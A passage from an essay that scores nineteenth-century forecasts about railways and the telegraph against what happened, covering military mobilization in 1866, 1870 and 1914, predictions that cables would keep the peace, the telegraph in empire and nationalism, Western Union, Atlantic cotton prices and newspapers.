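| 1859 | All French military traffic during the war in Italy | 604,000 | 86 days | 7,000 |
| 1866 | Prussian army to the Saxon and Austrian borders | 197,000 | 21 days | 9,400 |
| 1870 | German armies to the French border | 350,000 | 11 days | 32,000 |
| 1914 | German mobilization on all fronts | over 3 million | about two weeks | over 200,000 |

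These figures confirm Moltke's view. In 1866 he used five railway lines at once. This left his armies spread over more than 250 miles of frontier, but he brought them together on the battlefield at Königgrätz. Austria had only one line to the front and needed about twice as long. In 1870 French railways also carried men to the frontier quickly, but in the wrong order. The army sent regiments off before they were complete, and some reservists living in northern France had to report to a depot in Algeria before joining units in Alsace.

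List's forecast fits the wars of 1866 and 1870 badly, because in both the side with the better railway plan attacked and won. Königgrätz was only a few days' march from the Prussian border, and the Germans captured the French emperor at Sedan a month after crossing into France. Both attackers won their decisive battles before the loss of their railways could stop them.

List's predictions held up much better in 1914, when the attackers had farther to go. As the German right wing marched through Belgium toward Paris, the French commander, Joseph Joffre, moved troops by rail from Lorraine to form a new army near the capital, which struck the German flank at the Marne. In East Prussia, a German corps that had been facing one Russian army moved by train to face the other and helped destroy it at Tannenberg. List had described this kind of movement. But his main conclusion was wrong, since Europe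 went to war anyway, and the strength of the defense made the war longer.

### Beyond the last station

Trains could take an army to the frontier quickly, but once it marched beyond the railhead, the last usable station, its supplies had to follow by horse and wagon. Suppose an army corps needs 100 tons a day and a wagon carries one ton 15 miles a day. When the corps is 15 miles from the railhead, the round trip takes two days, so it needs 200 wagons. At 75 miles, the round trip takes ten days and it needs 1,000 wagons, plus more to make up for the part of the load that the horses eat.

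Troops were also easier to move by rail than supplies. Soldiers could get off a train in minutes and walk away, but supplies needed laborers, storage and wagons at the other end. In 1859 French soldiers reached Italy before much of their food and equipment. The Prussians had the same trouble in 1866, despite Moltke's planning. The historian Martin van Creveld reports in *Supplying War* (1977) that by the end of June nearly 18,000 tons of supplies were stuck on the railways behind the army, while bread went moldy and horses went hungry. In 1870 the French fortress of Toul blocked the main line to Paris until 23 September. By then the Germans had already surrounded the capital, having lived largely on what they took from French farms.

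A railway could supply an advancing army if the advance was slow enough for engineers to repair the track behind it. In 1864 the American general William Sherman used 473 miles of single track to supply 100,000 men and 35,000 animals as they advanced on Atlanta. In 1914 the Germans advanced faster than their engineers could repair the bridges and tunnels that Belgian and French troops had blown up. By early September the leading German armies were some 80 miles or more beyond their railheads.

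Some Prussian critics in the 1830s thought that railways would be good for moving supplies and heavy guns, but that infantry would usually arrive sooner on foot. In practice, railways were better at moving troops than at supplying them. List foresaw part of the difficulty when he said that an invader would lose the use of the line. Moltke learned the rest from the failures of 1866, after which Prussia reorganized its supply services and expanded its railway repair troops. Alfred von Schlieffen became chief of the General Staff in 1891, and his ideas shaped the attack of 1914. In van Creveld's view, Schlieffen gave the problem little attention.

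### Who foresaw the politics

Moltke predicted politics less well than he predicted the effects of railways. In 1841 he wrote that he believed in the much-ridiculed idea of a general European peace. By 1880, after planning three wars, he was calling perpetual peace a dream, "and not even a beautiful one". In 1890, in one of his last speeches to the German parliament, he warned that the next war might last seven years or thirty. The war that began in 1914 was shorter than that, but his warning was much closer than the few months that many staff officers had planned for.

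List had hoped that railways would help unite Germany, and he expected this to happen mainly through trade and travel. These did bring the German states closer together, but Prussia completed the union in 1871 by winning wars in which railways gave it an early advantage.

Engels, who had been wrong about the English revolution, made the best political forecast. In 1887 he predicted a world war in which eight to ten million soldiers would kill one another. He said the war would compress the devastation of the Thirty Years' War into three or four years and bring down crowns "by dozens". The First World War lasted a little over four years and killed about nine or ten million soldiers, and the German, Austrian, Russian and Ottoman monarchies all fell during it or soon afterward. Engels did not say when the war would start. He based the forecast on the arms race and on the alliances that followed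 Germany's seizure of Alsace-Lorraine, and said little about any one technology. He also expected the war to end in victory for the working class, or at least to make that victory inevitable.

Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker who had made his fortune in railways, argued in a six-volume study of 1898 that modern rifles would force armies into trenches, and that war would then drag on until hunger and revolution ended it. He was right about the trenches and, in Russia's case, about hunger and revolution. But he thought governments that understood this would conclude that war had become impossible. He also underestimated how long an industrial economy could keep fighting. Germany did so partly with explosives made from synthetic nitrogen.

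Fast mobilization also made a crisis more dangerous, because the country that started its trains first would have more men at the frontier. List had expected the speed of railways to discourage attack, but by 1892 soldiers saw the danger clearly. The French general Raoul de Boisdeffre, negotiating an alliance with Russia, told the tsar that mobilizing meant declaring war.

Historians disagree about how far the railway timetables caused the war of 1914. On 1 August the Kaiser, hoping that France would stay out, asked to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke's nephew, now chief of the General Staff, answered that it was impossible to change a plan that had taken a year to prepare. Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the staff's railway section, later published a book arguing that the trains could have taken most of the army east by the middle of the month.

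## The telegraph and the promise of peace

In the last days of July 1914, while their armies prepared to board trains, the German Kaiser and the Russian tsar sent each other telegrams signed "Willy" and "Nicky", asking for help in preventing a war. For more than sixty years, people had predicted that the telegraph would keep the peace. They reasoned that nations went to war over misunderstandings, which grew because letters took weeks to arrive, and that the telegraph would end the delay.

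### Who promised peace

Bektaş (2011) and Karagöl both collected forecasts of this kind, Bektaş in *Futurism, Universalism, and the Moral Agency of the Electric Telegraph*. The table lists some of the most definite ones.

| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Interest in the telegraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1850 | *The Times* | A cable to France would make the two countries work together for world peace | Sold news, which cables would speed up |
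| October 1856 | Samuel Morse | The telegraph would bring "a firmer peace" and a "universal union" | Inventor and promoter |
| August 1857 | Lord Carlisle | With an Atlantic cable, there could be no excuse for war | No known stake, but spoke at the cable's launch |
| August 1858 | *The Times* | War between Britain and the United States would be "almost impossible" | Sold news |
| August 1866 | *Lloyd's Weekly Newspaper* | The Atlantic cable would in time do away with armies and armored ships | Sold news |

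At a London dinner in his honor, Morse said that nations had a duty to give up pride and prejudice so that the telegraph could spread, although he expected the telegraph to cure these same faults. The next year he sailed with the cable fleet as electrician to one of the companies behind the project.

Carlisle, the Lord Lieutenant of Ireland, gave a speech on the island of Valentia just before the first attempt to lay an Atlantic cable. Field, who admired the speech and was the brother of the cable's chief promoter, reprints much of it in *The Story of the Atlantic Telegraph*. Its famous phrase about "eternal peace between the Old World and the New" was a pledge Carlisle asked his listeners to make, not a prediction. He also warned them that great projects often fail at first, and the cable broke about a week later.

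When the 1858 cable began working, Boston fired a hundred guns. *The Times* wrote that the telegraph had "half undone the Declaration of 1776", according to The Globalist's *Electrifying America* (2001). *The Times* also listed three recent disputes with the United States, over the boarding of ships to check their nationality, over fishing rights, and over British recruiting in America during the Crimean War. It said honest ministers could settle such differences by cable in a few hours.

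Bektaş cites the English bishop Edward Copleston as a believer with nothing to gain. Copleston could hardly sleep after seeing Wheatstone's telegraph in 1840, and wrote in his diary that electricity would "work incalculable change in human affairs". He was right, but the entry is too vague to score except on direction, and the part Bektaş quotes does not mention peace. H. G. Wells is a better example, because in 1901 he expected better communications to dissolve narrow loyalties and lead to a peaceful world state.

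The forecast about Britain and the United States came true. They have not fought each other since 1815, but they had already been at peace for forty-three years when the first cable opened. The cable did sometimes help, as in 1895, when President Cleveland threatened Britain over the border of Venezuela and the *New York World* cabled British public figures for messages of goodwill, which it printed at Christmas. But the fishing dispute lasted until arbitrators in The Hague decided it in 1910, forty-four years after the permanent cable opened.

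Britain and France cooperated, as *The Times* had predicted, but within four years they were fighting as allies in the Crimean War. European countries with telegraph lines between them went to war in 1859, 1864, 1866 and 1870.

### The doubters

In *Walden* (1854), the American writer Henry David Thoreau called inventions like the telegraph "improved means to an unimproved end". He wrote that people were in a hurry to connect Maine and Texas, though the two might have "nothing important to communicate". He expected the first news from a link under the Atlantic to be that Princess Adelaide had whooping cough. Taken literally, this was a poor forecast, because merchants soon had much to communicate. Bektaş reads it as a claim that faster messages would be no wiser or kinder than slow ones, and on that reading Thoreau was right.

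Several newspapers had similar doubts. During the celebrations of August 1858, the *Liverpool Mercury* expected fewer quarrels but wrote that the friendliness of the messages would depend on "the temper and character of those who send them". By 1865, after the first cable had failed and the American Civil War had strained relations, both the *Mercury* and *The Times* were more worried. *The Times* now called telegrams "hasty and imperfect", and the *Mercury* added that transmission errors could themselves start quarrels. Queen Victoria's greeting of 1858 had reached America so mangled that it caused disappointment.

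The *Daily News* made the best argument in October 1866. Europe already had a fairly complete telegraph network on land, yet its nations were converting their rifles into faster-firing breechloaders. The paper saw no reason why a wire under the ocean should make people more peaceful when wires on land had not. In 1869 *The Observer* likewise judged the Suez Canal by what had followed an earlier promise of peace. It recalled that people had expected the Great Exhibition of 1851 to begin an age of universal peace, and that the Crimean War had followed almost at once.

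### When the news came too late

The optimists' best historical example was the War of 1812. Britain had restricted neutral countries' trade with Napoleon's Europe, which angered the Americans. On 16 June 1812 the opposition in Parliament moved to repeal the restrictions, and the government gave way. The United States declared war on 18 June, before the news could cross the Atlantic. The war's last great battle, at New Orleans in January 1815, took place after diplomats had signed a peace treaty in Europe.

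A cable might well have prevented the declaration of war. But the fighting went on for more than two years after news of the repeal reached Washington that summer, partly because Britain still insisted on its right to take sailors off American ships. The historian David Paull Nickles, whose account Karagöl summarizes, also warns against concluding too much from 1812, because slow communication had helped to avert other wars between the two countries.

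Even after 1866, many diplomats avoided the cable because of its cost, which was at first $10 a word. Secretary of State William Seward's first coded telegram to France cost $19,540.50, three times his annual salary, according to Steury's (2004) review of Nickles's book *Under the Wire*. The State Department told its diplomats to telegraph only in emergencies and made them pay for messages it judged unnecessary.

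In 1870 the American minister in Paris reported the growing tension between France and Prussia in a letter that went by steamship and arrived after the war had started. On 13 July 1914 an American consular official in Budapest mailed a warning of war that reached Washington on 27 July, a day before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Diplomats who received telegrams often waited for a confirming letter in case the operators had made a mistake.

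Lord Napier, the British minister in Washington, predicted in 1858 that the telegraph would take something away from diplomacy but do much for peace. He was at least partly right about diplomacy. Foreign ministries could now send instructions daily, and ambassadors complained of losing their independence. Steury thinks the ambassadors exaggerated, because governments still hesitated to ignore a senior ambassador's advice.

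### Would a cable have helped in 1861?

In November 1861 an American warship stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* and seized two envoys of the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states. The transatlantic cable laid in 1858 no longer worked, so the news took nearly three weeks to reach London. Britain's ultimatum took almost as long to reach Washington, and the American government released the men at the end of December.

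*Lloyd's Weekly* claimed in 1866 that a cable would have prevented much of the bad feeling between the English and the Americans, because the Americans would have known at once what the English thought. *The Times* had argued the opposite in 1865, saying that each public would have heard about the other's anger before anyone could calm them down, and that the governments would have lost control.

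Nickles sides with *The Times*, arguing that the delay gave ministers time to soften the ultimatum and both publics time to cool off. Part of this argument is weak, because the British softened the ultimatum in the few days before they sent it, and they could have done so even if there had been a cable. The weeks that messages spent at sea probably mattered more in Washington, where the House of Representatives had voted its thanks to the captain who seized the envoys and Lincoln's government needed time to back down. Nobody can know how a faster crisis would have ended, but the affair is poor evidence that delay caused wars.

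### Governments that wanted a war

In July 1870 France objected to a plan to put a Prussian prince on the Spanish throne. The prince's father withdrew his candidacy on 12 July, but France then demanded that King Wilhelm of Prussia promise never to allow it again. The king, who was at the spa town of Ems, politely refused. An official telegraphed an account to Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian prime minister. Bismarck shortened it so that the king seemed to have snubbed the French ambassador, then released it to the press that evening. France declared war six days later.

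TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics* suggests that the slower diplomacy of earlier times might have resolved the crisis. That is possible, but influential people in both governments wanted a confrontation. Bismarck deliberately created a misunderstanding, and the telegraph helped him spread it across Europe within hours.

Historians disagree about how much the telegraph's speed mattered in 1914. Nickles argues in *Under the Wire* that faster disputes led statesmen to make more emotional decisions. According to Karagöl's summary of Nickles's account, many diplomats were on holiday that July until Austria-Hungary sent Serbia its ultimatum, and Austro-Hungarian leaders who wanted war used the telegraph's speed to leave the other powers no time to mediate. Steury replies that speed "certainly was not the issue", because Austria-Hungary took more than three weeks after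 the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to issue the ultimatum.

Each description fits a different part of the crisis. Between 28 June and 23 July the governments had plenty of time to talk and hardly used it. Then Austria-Hungary gave Serbia forty-eight hours to answer its ultimatum, a limit that would have been useless if news of it had taken weeks to reach the other capitals. By 4 August all the main European powers except Italy were at war.

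According to CircleID's *Telegraph 1914 to Twitter 2014* (2014), the emperors' telegrams crossed on 29 and 30 July and added to the confusion. Most historians treat this as a minor episode. More time might have helped the mediators, but clearer messages would not have changed the minds of leaders in Vienna who had already chosen war.

Telegrams were also easier to intercept than letters. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. He sent the offer through an American diplomatic channel that Washington had made available for peace negotiations. The telegram passed over British-controlled cables, and British naval intelligence read it. American newspapers published it on 1 March, and the United States declared war on Germany about a month later.

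### Armies at the end of a wire

Forecasts about control were more accurate than those about peace. In 1845 *The Times* predicted that within a few years the telegraph would turn Britain into a single nervous system with London as its brain. It expected that a distant town would be able to report an emergency and learn at once that help would arrive within twenty-four hours. This was roughly right for Britain, and governments soon used the telegraph to direct armies abroad as well.

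*A Double-Edged Sword* (Headrick, 2010) notes that the telegraph let the British and French governments interfere in the conduct of the Crimean War. The governments had wanted control, but their generals did not always benefit. The French commander, Aimable Pélissier, complained of the paralyzing effect of being at the end of an electric wire.

Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general who brought the telegraph to India, called it a "political reinforcement" in 1854. His government had used it to complete in less than a day an exchange of messages that would once have taken a month. In 1857, much of northern India rose against the British. On 11 May, two young telegraph officers in Delhi warned the army at Ambala that the revolt had reached their city. A *Times* correspondent wrote that without the telegraph, the commander-in-chief would have lost the effect of half his force.

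Singh (2007) goes further in *Did the Telegraph Save the British in 1857?*, arguing that British rule might have ended ninety years earlier if the rebels had understood the telegraph and tried to disrupt it. But the rebels did destroy several hundred miles of line. The armies of Madras and Bombay also stayed out of the revolt, and many Sikhs and Gurkhas fought for the British. Dasgupta (2020) warns in *Tracing the Telecom Growth* against exaggerating how much information the telegraph carried in 1857. Dalhousie's forecast was right in direction, but the claim that the telegraph alone saved British India is much harder to support.

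News of the revolt in India took forty days to reach London. The government hurriedly signed a fifty-year contract for a telegraph cable through the Red Sea, but according to Headrick, the cable broke before it carried a message. The short-lived Atlantic cable was more useful. The army no longer needed a regiment in Canada for India, and in August 1858 the cable carried an order telling the regiment not to sail for home, which saved the government the cost of moving the troops.

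### The same wires in other hands

In 1887 J. Henniker Heaton, a member of Parliament who campaigned for cheaper postage and telegrams, predicted that the British Empire would escape the fate of Rome. He said that letters and "two or three slender wires" would hold it together better than warships or legions. Within twenty years, Indian nationalists were using the telegraph against British rule.

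In Headrick's account, the network cost so much that the government could not reserve it for its own use, so it sold the service to the public. The Indian middle class could afford telegrams, and the government later lowered the rates for newspapers. The revolt of 1857 had failed partly because it stayed in one region. But when the viceroy announced the partition of Bengal, news of the protests and the boycott of British goods spread across India by post and telegraph. The Indian National Congress later used telegrams to keep in touch with its regional offices. According to The Hindu, Congress supporters cut telegraph lines in 1942 during the campaign to make the British leave.

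Headrick also thinks that news of Japan's victory over Russia in 1905 gave Indian nationalism a great push. Bektaş thinks this puts far too much weight on one piece of news. Either way, India became independent in 1947. Heaton's forecast looked good for a few decades and then failed, partly because the people he expected the telegraph to bind could also send telegrams.

Marx made a better forecast in 1853, when he wrote that the telegraph would strengthen and perpetuate the political unity that Britain had imposed on India by force. He did not foresee that nationalists would organize by telegraph, and the partition of 1947 counts against his forecast of lasting unity. But he allowed that a more united India might throw off British rule.

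The Ottoman Empire had a similar experience. Sultan Abdülhamid II had a telegraph office in his palace, from which he could dismiss a distant governor almost instantly. The Young Turks, who ended his reign in 1909, organized over the same network, and one of their leaders, Talat Pasha, had started out as a telegraph clerk. Bektaş adds that in 1915 Ottoman officials used the telegraph to organize the massacres of Armenians.

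### Thomson on Home Rule

At a celebration of the telegraph's fiftieth anniversary in July 1887, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, observed that Dublin could now send its complaints to London at 462 words a minute. He said this proved the "utter scientific absurdity of any sentimental need for a separate Parliament in Ireland".

Thomson had a professional interest, since he was knighted for his work on the Atlantic cable. He also had a political interest. He was born in Belfast, and he was among the Liberals who left the party after its leader, William Gladstone, proposed Home Rule, or limited self-government for Ireland, in 1886.

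Thomson's claim, which he presented as a demonstration, implied that the demand for an Irish parliament would fade as communication improved. But the House of Commons passed a Home Rule bill in 1893, which the Lords rejected. Parliament passed another in 1914 and suspended it because of the First World War. In 1916 sympathizers at the Valentia cable station, on the island where Carlisle had spoken of eternal peace, sent coded news of the Easter Rising to New York. Most of Ireland became self-governing in 1922. Even Northern Ireland, where most people shared Thomson's wish to stay in the United Kingdom, got its own parliament in 1921.

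He did not say when the effect would come or how large it would be, so we can judge only the direction and cause he predicted, and he was wrong about both. Irish nationalists wanted to make decisions in Dublin, and being able to send complaints to London faster did not give them that.

### Belief, promotion or good manners

Bektaş concludes that by the 1890s the telegraph had generally fulfilled its political, military and commercial promises, while the moral ones remain unfulfilled today. The military part of this judgment is still convincing, but whether the political part is right depends on the date. In the 1890s the telegraph seemed to be strengthening the British and Ottoman empires, but within about sixty years nationalists had broken up both with its help.

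The telegraph mostly failed to fulfil the moral promises made for it, but it did lead to some cooperation between states. Lines that crossed frontiers needed common rules and prices, so in 1865 twenty European states founded the International Telegraph Union, often described as the first modern intergovernmental organization. This was an indirect effect, and a modest version of the union Morse had wanted. Prussia and Austria, both founding members, went to war with each other the next year.

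Historians also dispute whether the people who promised peace believed what they said. Ben Marsden and Crosbie Smith say that promoters routinely talked about the future to build confidence in an unproven technology. Graeme Gooday goes further and treats predictions about electricity as attempts to bring about the predicted future by persuading enough people of it. Bektaş accepts that promotion was one motive but thinks many people were sincere.

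It is hard to separate belief in the telegraph's promise of peace from financial interest in it. W. H. Russell, a reporter for *The Times*, praised Carlisle's speech for recognizing the telegraph as a "conservator of peace", and in 1865 the cable company hired him as its official chronicler. The *Liverpool Mercury*, however, doubted that the cable would bring peace, although the port's merchants stood to gain a great deal from it.

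Some of the talk of peace was probably just politeness. The mayors of New York and London exchanged flowery messages in 1858 because etiquette required it. When Germany opened an Atlantic cable in 1900, President McKinley telegraphed the Kaiser that such ties would help nations advance "in their paths of peace". Britain cut Germany's Atlantic cables on 5 August 1914, hours after declaring war.

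## The telegraph in markets, newspapers and business

In February 1838 Samuel Morse wrote to Francis O. J. Smith, who chaired the House Committee on Commerce, warning that a company of speculators with a monopoly of his telegraph might enrich itself "at the expense of the bankruptcy of thousands". He thought a government monopoly could do great harm too. He suggested that the government buy the rights, run a telegraph for its own messages and sell licenses to competing private companies.

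That April, Smith's committee agreed that the government alone should control the telegraph. Morse hoped to sell his patent rights to the government, and Smith took a share in them at about the time he signed the committee's report.

### The Postmaster General's doubts

Congress paid $30,000 for Morse's trial line between Washington and Baltimore. Invention & Technology's *The Selling of Samuel Morse* recounts that the Postmaster General, Charles Wickliffe, was so sure the line would fail that he left it out of his annual reports. The line worked, and the Post Office opened it to the public in April 1845, but few people used it. In its first six months it took in about $400 and cost about $3,000 to run.

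Wickliffe's successor, Cave Johnson, reported that the line had not convinced him that revenue could match expenses "under any rate of postage that can be adopted". The government turned down Morse's offer to sell it the telegraph for $100,000. Johnson thought highly of the telegraph, although American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* lists his remark among the foolish predictions of experts. According to USPS Link's *What hath God wrought?*, he called the telegraph "vastly superior to any other ever devised by the genius of man" for spreading information and urged the government to keep control of it. He considered it too powerful to leave to private owners without legal limits. USPS's *Telegraph* (2008) dates the sale of the government lines to March 1847, when Johnson was short of money and unsure that Congress would provide more.

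Johnson based his judgment on an unusual line. The two cities were only 40 miles apart and already had excellent mail service, and Invention & Technology says nobody had expected the line to cover its costs. Private companies made longer lines profitable. In 1876 the largest of them, Western Union, took in about $10 million, about a third of it profit.

Johnson's doubt was more accurate as a forecast about telegraphs run by a post office. The British Post Office took over the country's inland telegraphs in 1870. Frank Scudamore, the official who planned the takeover, had estimated that operating expenses would take 51 to 56 percent of gross earnings. Over the following decades they averaged more than 92.5 percent, and the accumulated deficits came to about a quarter of the capital invested. W. S. Jevons, who had argued for the takeover a few years after writing *The Coal Question*, was among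 those disappointed by the results. Some of the loss came from charging low rates and keeping offices in small towns, which a private company might not have done.

Scientific American's *The Postal Telegraph Bill* noted that "far-sighted men" had confidently predicted that telegraphs would become part of national post offices. They were right about most of Europe, but in the United States the Post Office ran the telegraph again only briefly, around the end of the First World War. Congress returned it to private owners in July 1919.

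### Western Union as a monopoly

Morse's warning about private monopoly soon looked well founded. Western Union absorbed its two main rivals in 1866. By 1876 the company had more than 7,000 offices and 185,000 miles of wire and carried nearly 20 million messages a year, American Heritage reports.

Postmaster General John Creswell complained in 1873 that "arbitrary rates" and "unnecessarily high charges" almost kept ordinary people from using the telegraph. William Orton, Western Union's president, answered in *A Letter to the Postmaster-General* that rates were about half what they had been six years earlier. He also wrote that the government had abandoned the Washington–Baltimore line on Cave Johnson's recommendation, but Johnson had wanted the government to keep control.

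The two men were arguing partly over price, because an act of 1866 let the government buy the telegraph companies at a valuation. Creswell estimated that a new system of the same extent would cost $11.88 million. His one expert witness estimated about $18.25 million before import duties, which Orton said would raise the total above $20 million. Orton said the companies' property had a market value of at least $50 million. Even by the witness's estimate, poles, wire and instruments accounted for less than half of that value. Expected growth may explain some of the difference, but investors probably also expected profits that a new competitor would find hard to take away.

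The thousands of bankruptcies Morse had warned of did not follow. He had imagined owners who kept valuable news for themselves, but Western Union made its money by carrying everyone's messages. People remained suspicious of the company, especially after the financier Jay Gould took control of it in 1881. *Government and the Telegraph*, an 1891 article in the socialist newspaper *The People*, quotes the Postmaster General of the day as saying it had been "an evil hour for the people" when the telegraph left the Post Office.

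Ocean cables also came under the control of a few people. Müller (2010), in *The transatlantic telegraphs and the Class of 1866*, finds that a group of engineers and financiers from the Atlantic cable project came to dominate the business worldwide. The best known was John Pender, a textile merchant. Thirteen cables were working across the North Atlantic by 1900, but fewer than thirteen competitors ran them.

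### Twenty percent on a dying cable

In late August 1858 the first Atlantic cable carried its first news dispatch. The *New York Tribune* estimated that the cable company's net income "cannot be less than 20 per cent" on its capital, "even with the present cable", according to an article reproduced in the Walt Whitman Archive's *Yesterday's Great News*. It added that later cables would cost less and that such profits would attract competitors.

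The estimate was reasonable if the cable worked as well as people believed. The company had started with £350,000 of capital, so a 20 percent return meant £70,000 a year. The article gives the speed as two words a minute, or nearly 3,000 words a day. Working six days a week, the company could have earned £70,000 by charging about one and a half shillings a word on top of its running costs. But Queen Victoria's greeting had crossed at about six words an hour. At that speed the company would have needed to charge about twenty times as much.

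The cable went silent within days, and the company had earned practically nothing from it. On 17 September the Wilmington Journal of North Carolina suggested a company motto meaning "We're dumb now, and are likely to stay so". According to another article at the Walt Whitman Archive, people kept writing to newspapers in New York and London to argue that no message had ever crossed and that insiders had invented the messages to run up the stock. The article expressed doubt about this claim.

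A return of that size looked possible again in 1866, when investors in a new company put up £600,000 for a cable in exchange for a first claim on up to £150,000 a year, or 25 percent. Even a short message at first cost at least £20, about $100. New companies then laid more cables, as the *Tribune* had expected, and after a price war in the 1880s the rate settled at a shilling a word. The *Tribune* was right about cheaper cables and competition, but completely wrong about the cable it was writing about.

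### Cotton prices on two sides of an ocean

Two days after the permanent cable began working, the *New York Evening Post* predicted that it would "tend to equalize prices" and remove an element of uncertainty from trade in bonds and goods. *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender 2018) tested this forecast on cotton, which made up more than half of American exports.

A cotton merchant in New York had to guess what a cargo would sell for in Liverpool. On 30 September 1865, strong demand from spinners and a downward correction to the estimated stock of cotton began pushing up the Liverpool price, which rose 12 percent in two days. The next steamer to reach New York had left too early to carry the news, so merchants there did not learn of the rise until 9 October. Until then, they shipped too little cotton to Liverpool, where demand was strongest. When the news arrived, the New York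 price jumped and exports increased.

Steinwender collected daily newspaper reports of the price of one grade of cotton in both cities, along with exports and the age of the latest news. The data cover 604 working days, from a year before the cable opened to a year after.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for news to cross, in working days | 10.0 | 1.3 | −87% |
| New York price, in pence per pound | 15.55 | 11.51 | −26% |
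| Liverpool price, in pence per pound | 18.11 | 13.16 | −27% |
| Difference between the two prices | 2.56 | 1.65 | −35% |
| Daily exports to Liverpool, in bales | 460 | 632 | +37% |

A comparison of two years could pick up other changes, especially so soon after the Civil War, so Steinwender allowed for freight charges and the supply of cotton reaching New York. She also used variation in the age of news caused by weather that delayed some steamers and by occasional cable breakdowns. Price differences were less stable when the news was older, although this result is weaker when she looks only at variation within each period. A more convincing check is that New York prices before the cable followed the ten-day-old Liverpool prices that ships had brought, and did not respond to the previous day's price, which nobody in New York could know.

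The price difference fell partly because cotton prices fell generally. As a share of the New York price, it fell only from about 16 percent to 14 percent. The evidence that the difference became much steadier is stronger, since its variance fell by 93 percent. The size of the rise in exports is also uncertain. Fear of a war between Austria and Prussia stopped shipments for about four weeks in May 1866, and leaving out those weeks reduces the increase to about a quarter.

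Steinwender estimates that the cable produced a gain worth 8 percent of the annual value of American cotton exports. About three-quarters of this came from sending cotton at better times, and the rest from sending more of it. The *Evening Post* was right about the direction, the cause and the date. Its forecast covered bonds too, and Kenneth Garbade and William Silber, whom Steinwender cites, found that the cable narrowed price differences for securities. But cotton exports became more uneven, because merchants could now respond to each change in demand.

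In 1858 one doubter asked whether cotton speculators in New York and New Orleans gained or lost any more money by learning prices in five minutes instead of five days. Pessimists Archive reproduces the clipping without naming the newspaper. Steinwender's figures show that faster news changed how much cotton went where, and when, although in speculation one trader's gain can simply be another's loss if everyone gets the news sooner.

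The cable also encouraged speculation. News now traveled faster than ships, so merchants could sell cotton that was still at sea. Trade in futures, which are contracts to deliver goods later at a price fixed in advance, grew from this in the late 1860s and the 1870s. Morse had been right to connect the telegraph with speculation, although futures also let merchants and spinners protect themselves against price changes. He had feared that a few people would keep the news to themselves, but the exchanges in New York and Liverpool had newsrooms where merchants could read foreign cotton prices for free.

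The *Courier and Enquirer*, another New York newspaper quoted in the 1858 article at the Walt Whitman Archive, expected the cable to end the waste of shipping gold across the Atlantic only to send it back. It also expected the cable to "check and abate" wider financial trouble. Banks later settled many debts by telegraphic transfer, but financial panics continued, and those of 1873 and 1907 affected both sides of the ocean.

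### Would the telegraph ruin the newspapers?

On 17 May 1845 the *New York Herald* predicted that papers that merely circulated news "must submit to destiny, and go out of existence". Readex's *Defying Destiny* attributes the article to the *Herald*'s editor, James Gordon Bennett. Newspapers had competed for years to get news first, using fast boats, pony expresses and carrier pigeons. Now the telegraph office would have it before any of them, and merchants could buy it there. But Bennett expected journalism with "intellect, mind and originality" to become more influential, and he thought his own paper would survive.

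American daily newspapers increased from 254 in 1850 to 971 in 1880, and their combined circulation grew from about 760,000 to 3.6 million. Bennett had overlooked the difficulty of reaching readers, since a telegraph could bring a report to one office within minutes but only a printing press could get it to thousands of people. According to Readex, he was also wrong about what would sell, because readers wanted more news and fewer long reflections on distant events. The *Herald* gained readers during the Civil War with 63 reporters in the field, according to Gale's *information is speed*. Müller's *Media Tycoons and their Global Public* describes how Bennett's son later ran four newspapers and a submarine cable company.

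Bennett was closer to the truth about who would control the raw news. Telegraphing reports separately was expensive, so newspapers shared the cost. Several New York papers formed the Associated Press (AP) in 1846, and Julius Reuter opened his London office in 1851. In 1870 Reuters and the main French and German agencies divided much of the world into territories for collecting and selling news. Western Union gave the AP favorable rates, and the AP's member papers agreed not to support rival telegraph companies. Newspapers outside the AP were at a serious disadvantage.

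Another complaint was that telegraph news was "superficial, sudden, unsifted, too fast for the truth". Using Data's *Too fast for the truth* dates these words to the *New York Times* of 19 August 1858, while the first cable was working. They may not have been the newspaper's own view.

The cable's first news dispatch, for example, reported peace with China, and the *Herald* wrote that every merchant interested in tea or silk now knew that the obstacles to trade had gone. Negotiators had signed treaties, but the fighting resumed in 1859, and British and French troops entered Beijing the next year. The head of the United Press news agency made a worse mistake on 7 November 1918, when he cabled from France that the First World War was over. Americans celebrated in the streets four days before the armistice.

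The complaint was right about the danger, but it gave no reason to think that slow news was more accurate. A false report that arrived by ship could go uncorrected for weeks, whereas Washington denied the armistice report the same day.

### Railways, large firms and idle ships

Most American forecasts of the telegraph's uses concerned government, news and trade. They contained little about running trains, which became one of the telegraph's most valuable uses. Many American railways had only one track, so trains going in opposite directions could pass only at sidings. The timetable fixed the meeting places, and if one train was late, the other had to wait. In 1851 Charles Minot, superintendent of the Erie Railroad, telegraphed ahead to hold an oncoming train so that his own could proceed. Changing meeting places by telegraph let railways run more trains without paying for a second track.

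People in Britain had already seen that railways could use the telegraph. In 1842 William Cooke published a pamphlet on using it to run single-track lines safely. Invention & Technology reports that investors paid £115,000 in 1845 for a large stake in his and Wheatstone's telegraph, expecting to license it to railways. The Americans may have missed the idea because Morse was trying to sell his telegraph to Congress, while Cooke's customers were railway companies.

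Hardly anyone seems to have foreseen what the telegraph would do for large firms. By the 1880s Chicago meatpackers were using it to match the number of animals they slaughtered to orders from distant cities, and to direct refrigerated railway cars to wherever meat was short. Shipowners could use it to send ships to ports where cargo was waiting. Byron Lew and Bruce Cater, cited by Steinwender, argue that this lowered transport costs by keeping ships fuller. These indirect effects came only after companies had reorganized their work around fast messages.

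*A Retrospective Technology Assessment* (Coates and Finn, 1979) bears on whether a careful study could have predicted such effects. It applies technology assessment, which normally tries to work out a new technology's effects on society before it spreads, to the 1866 cable. Assessing an old technology allows a comparison with what happened, but the assessors already know to consider matters such as ship movements. American Heritage quotes Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist who studied forecasts about the telephone, on the difficulty of explaining even the past: "Post-diction is almost as hard as prediction".

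### Orton and the telephone

According to American Heritage, Orton turned down a chance in late 1876 to buy all of Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents for $100,000, the same price Morse had asked the government to pay for his telegraph. Much of what historians know about the offer comes from the later recollections of Bell's assistant, Thomas Watson. The scornful question attributed to Orton, about what use the company could make of "an electrical toy," is hearsay.

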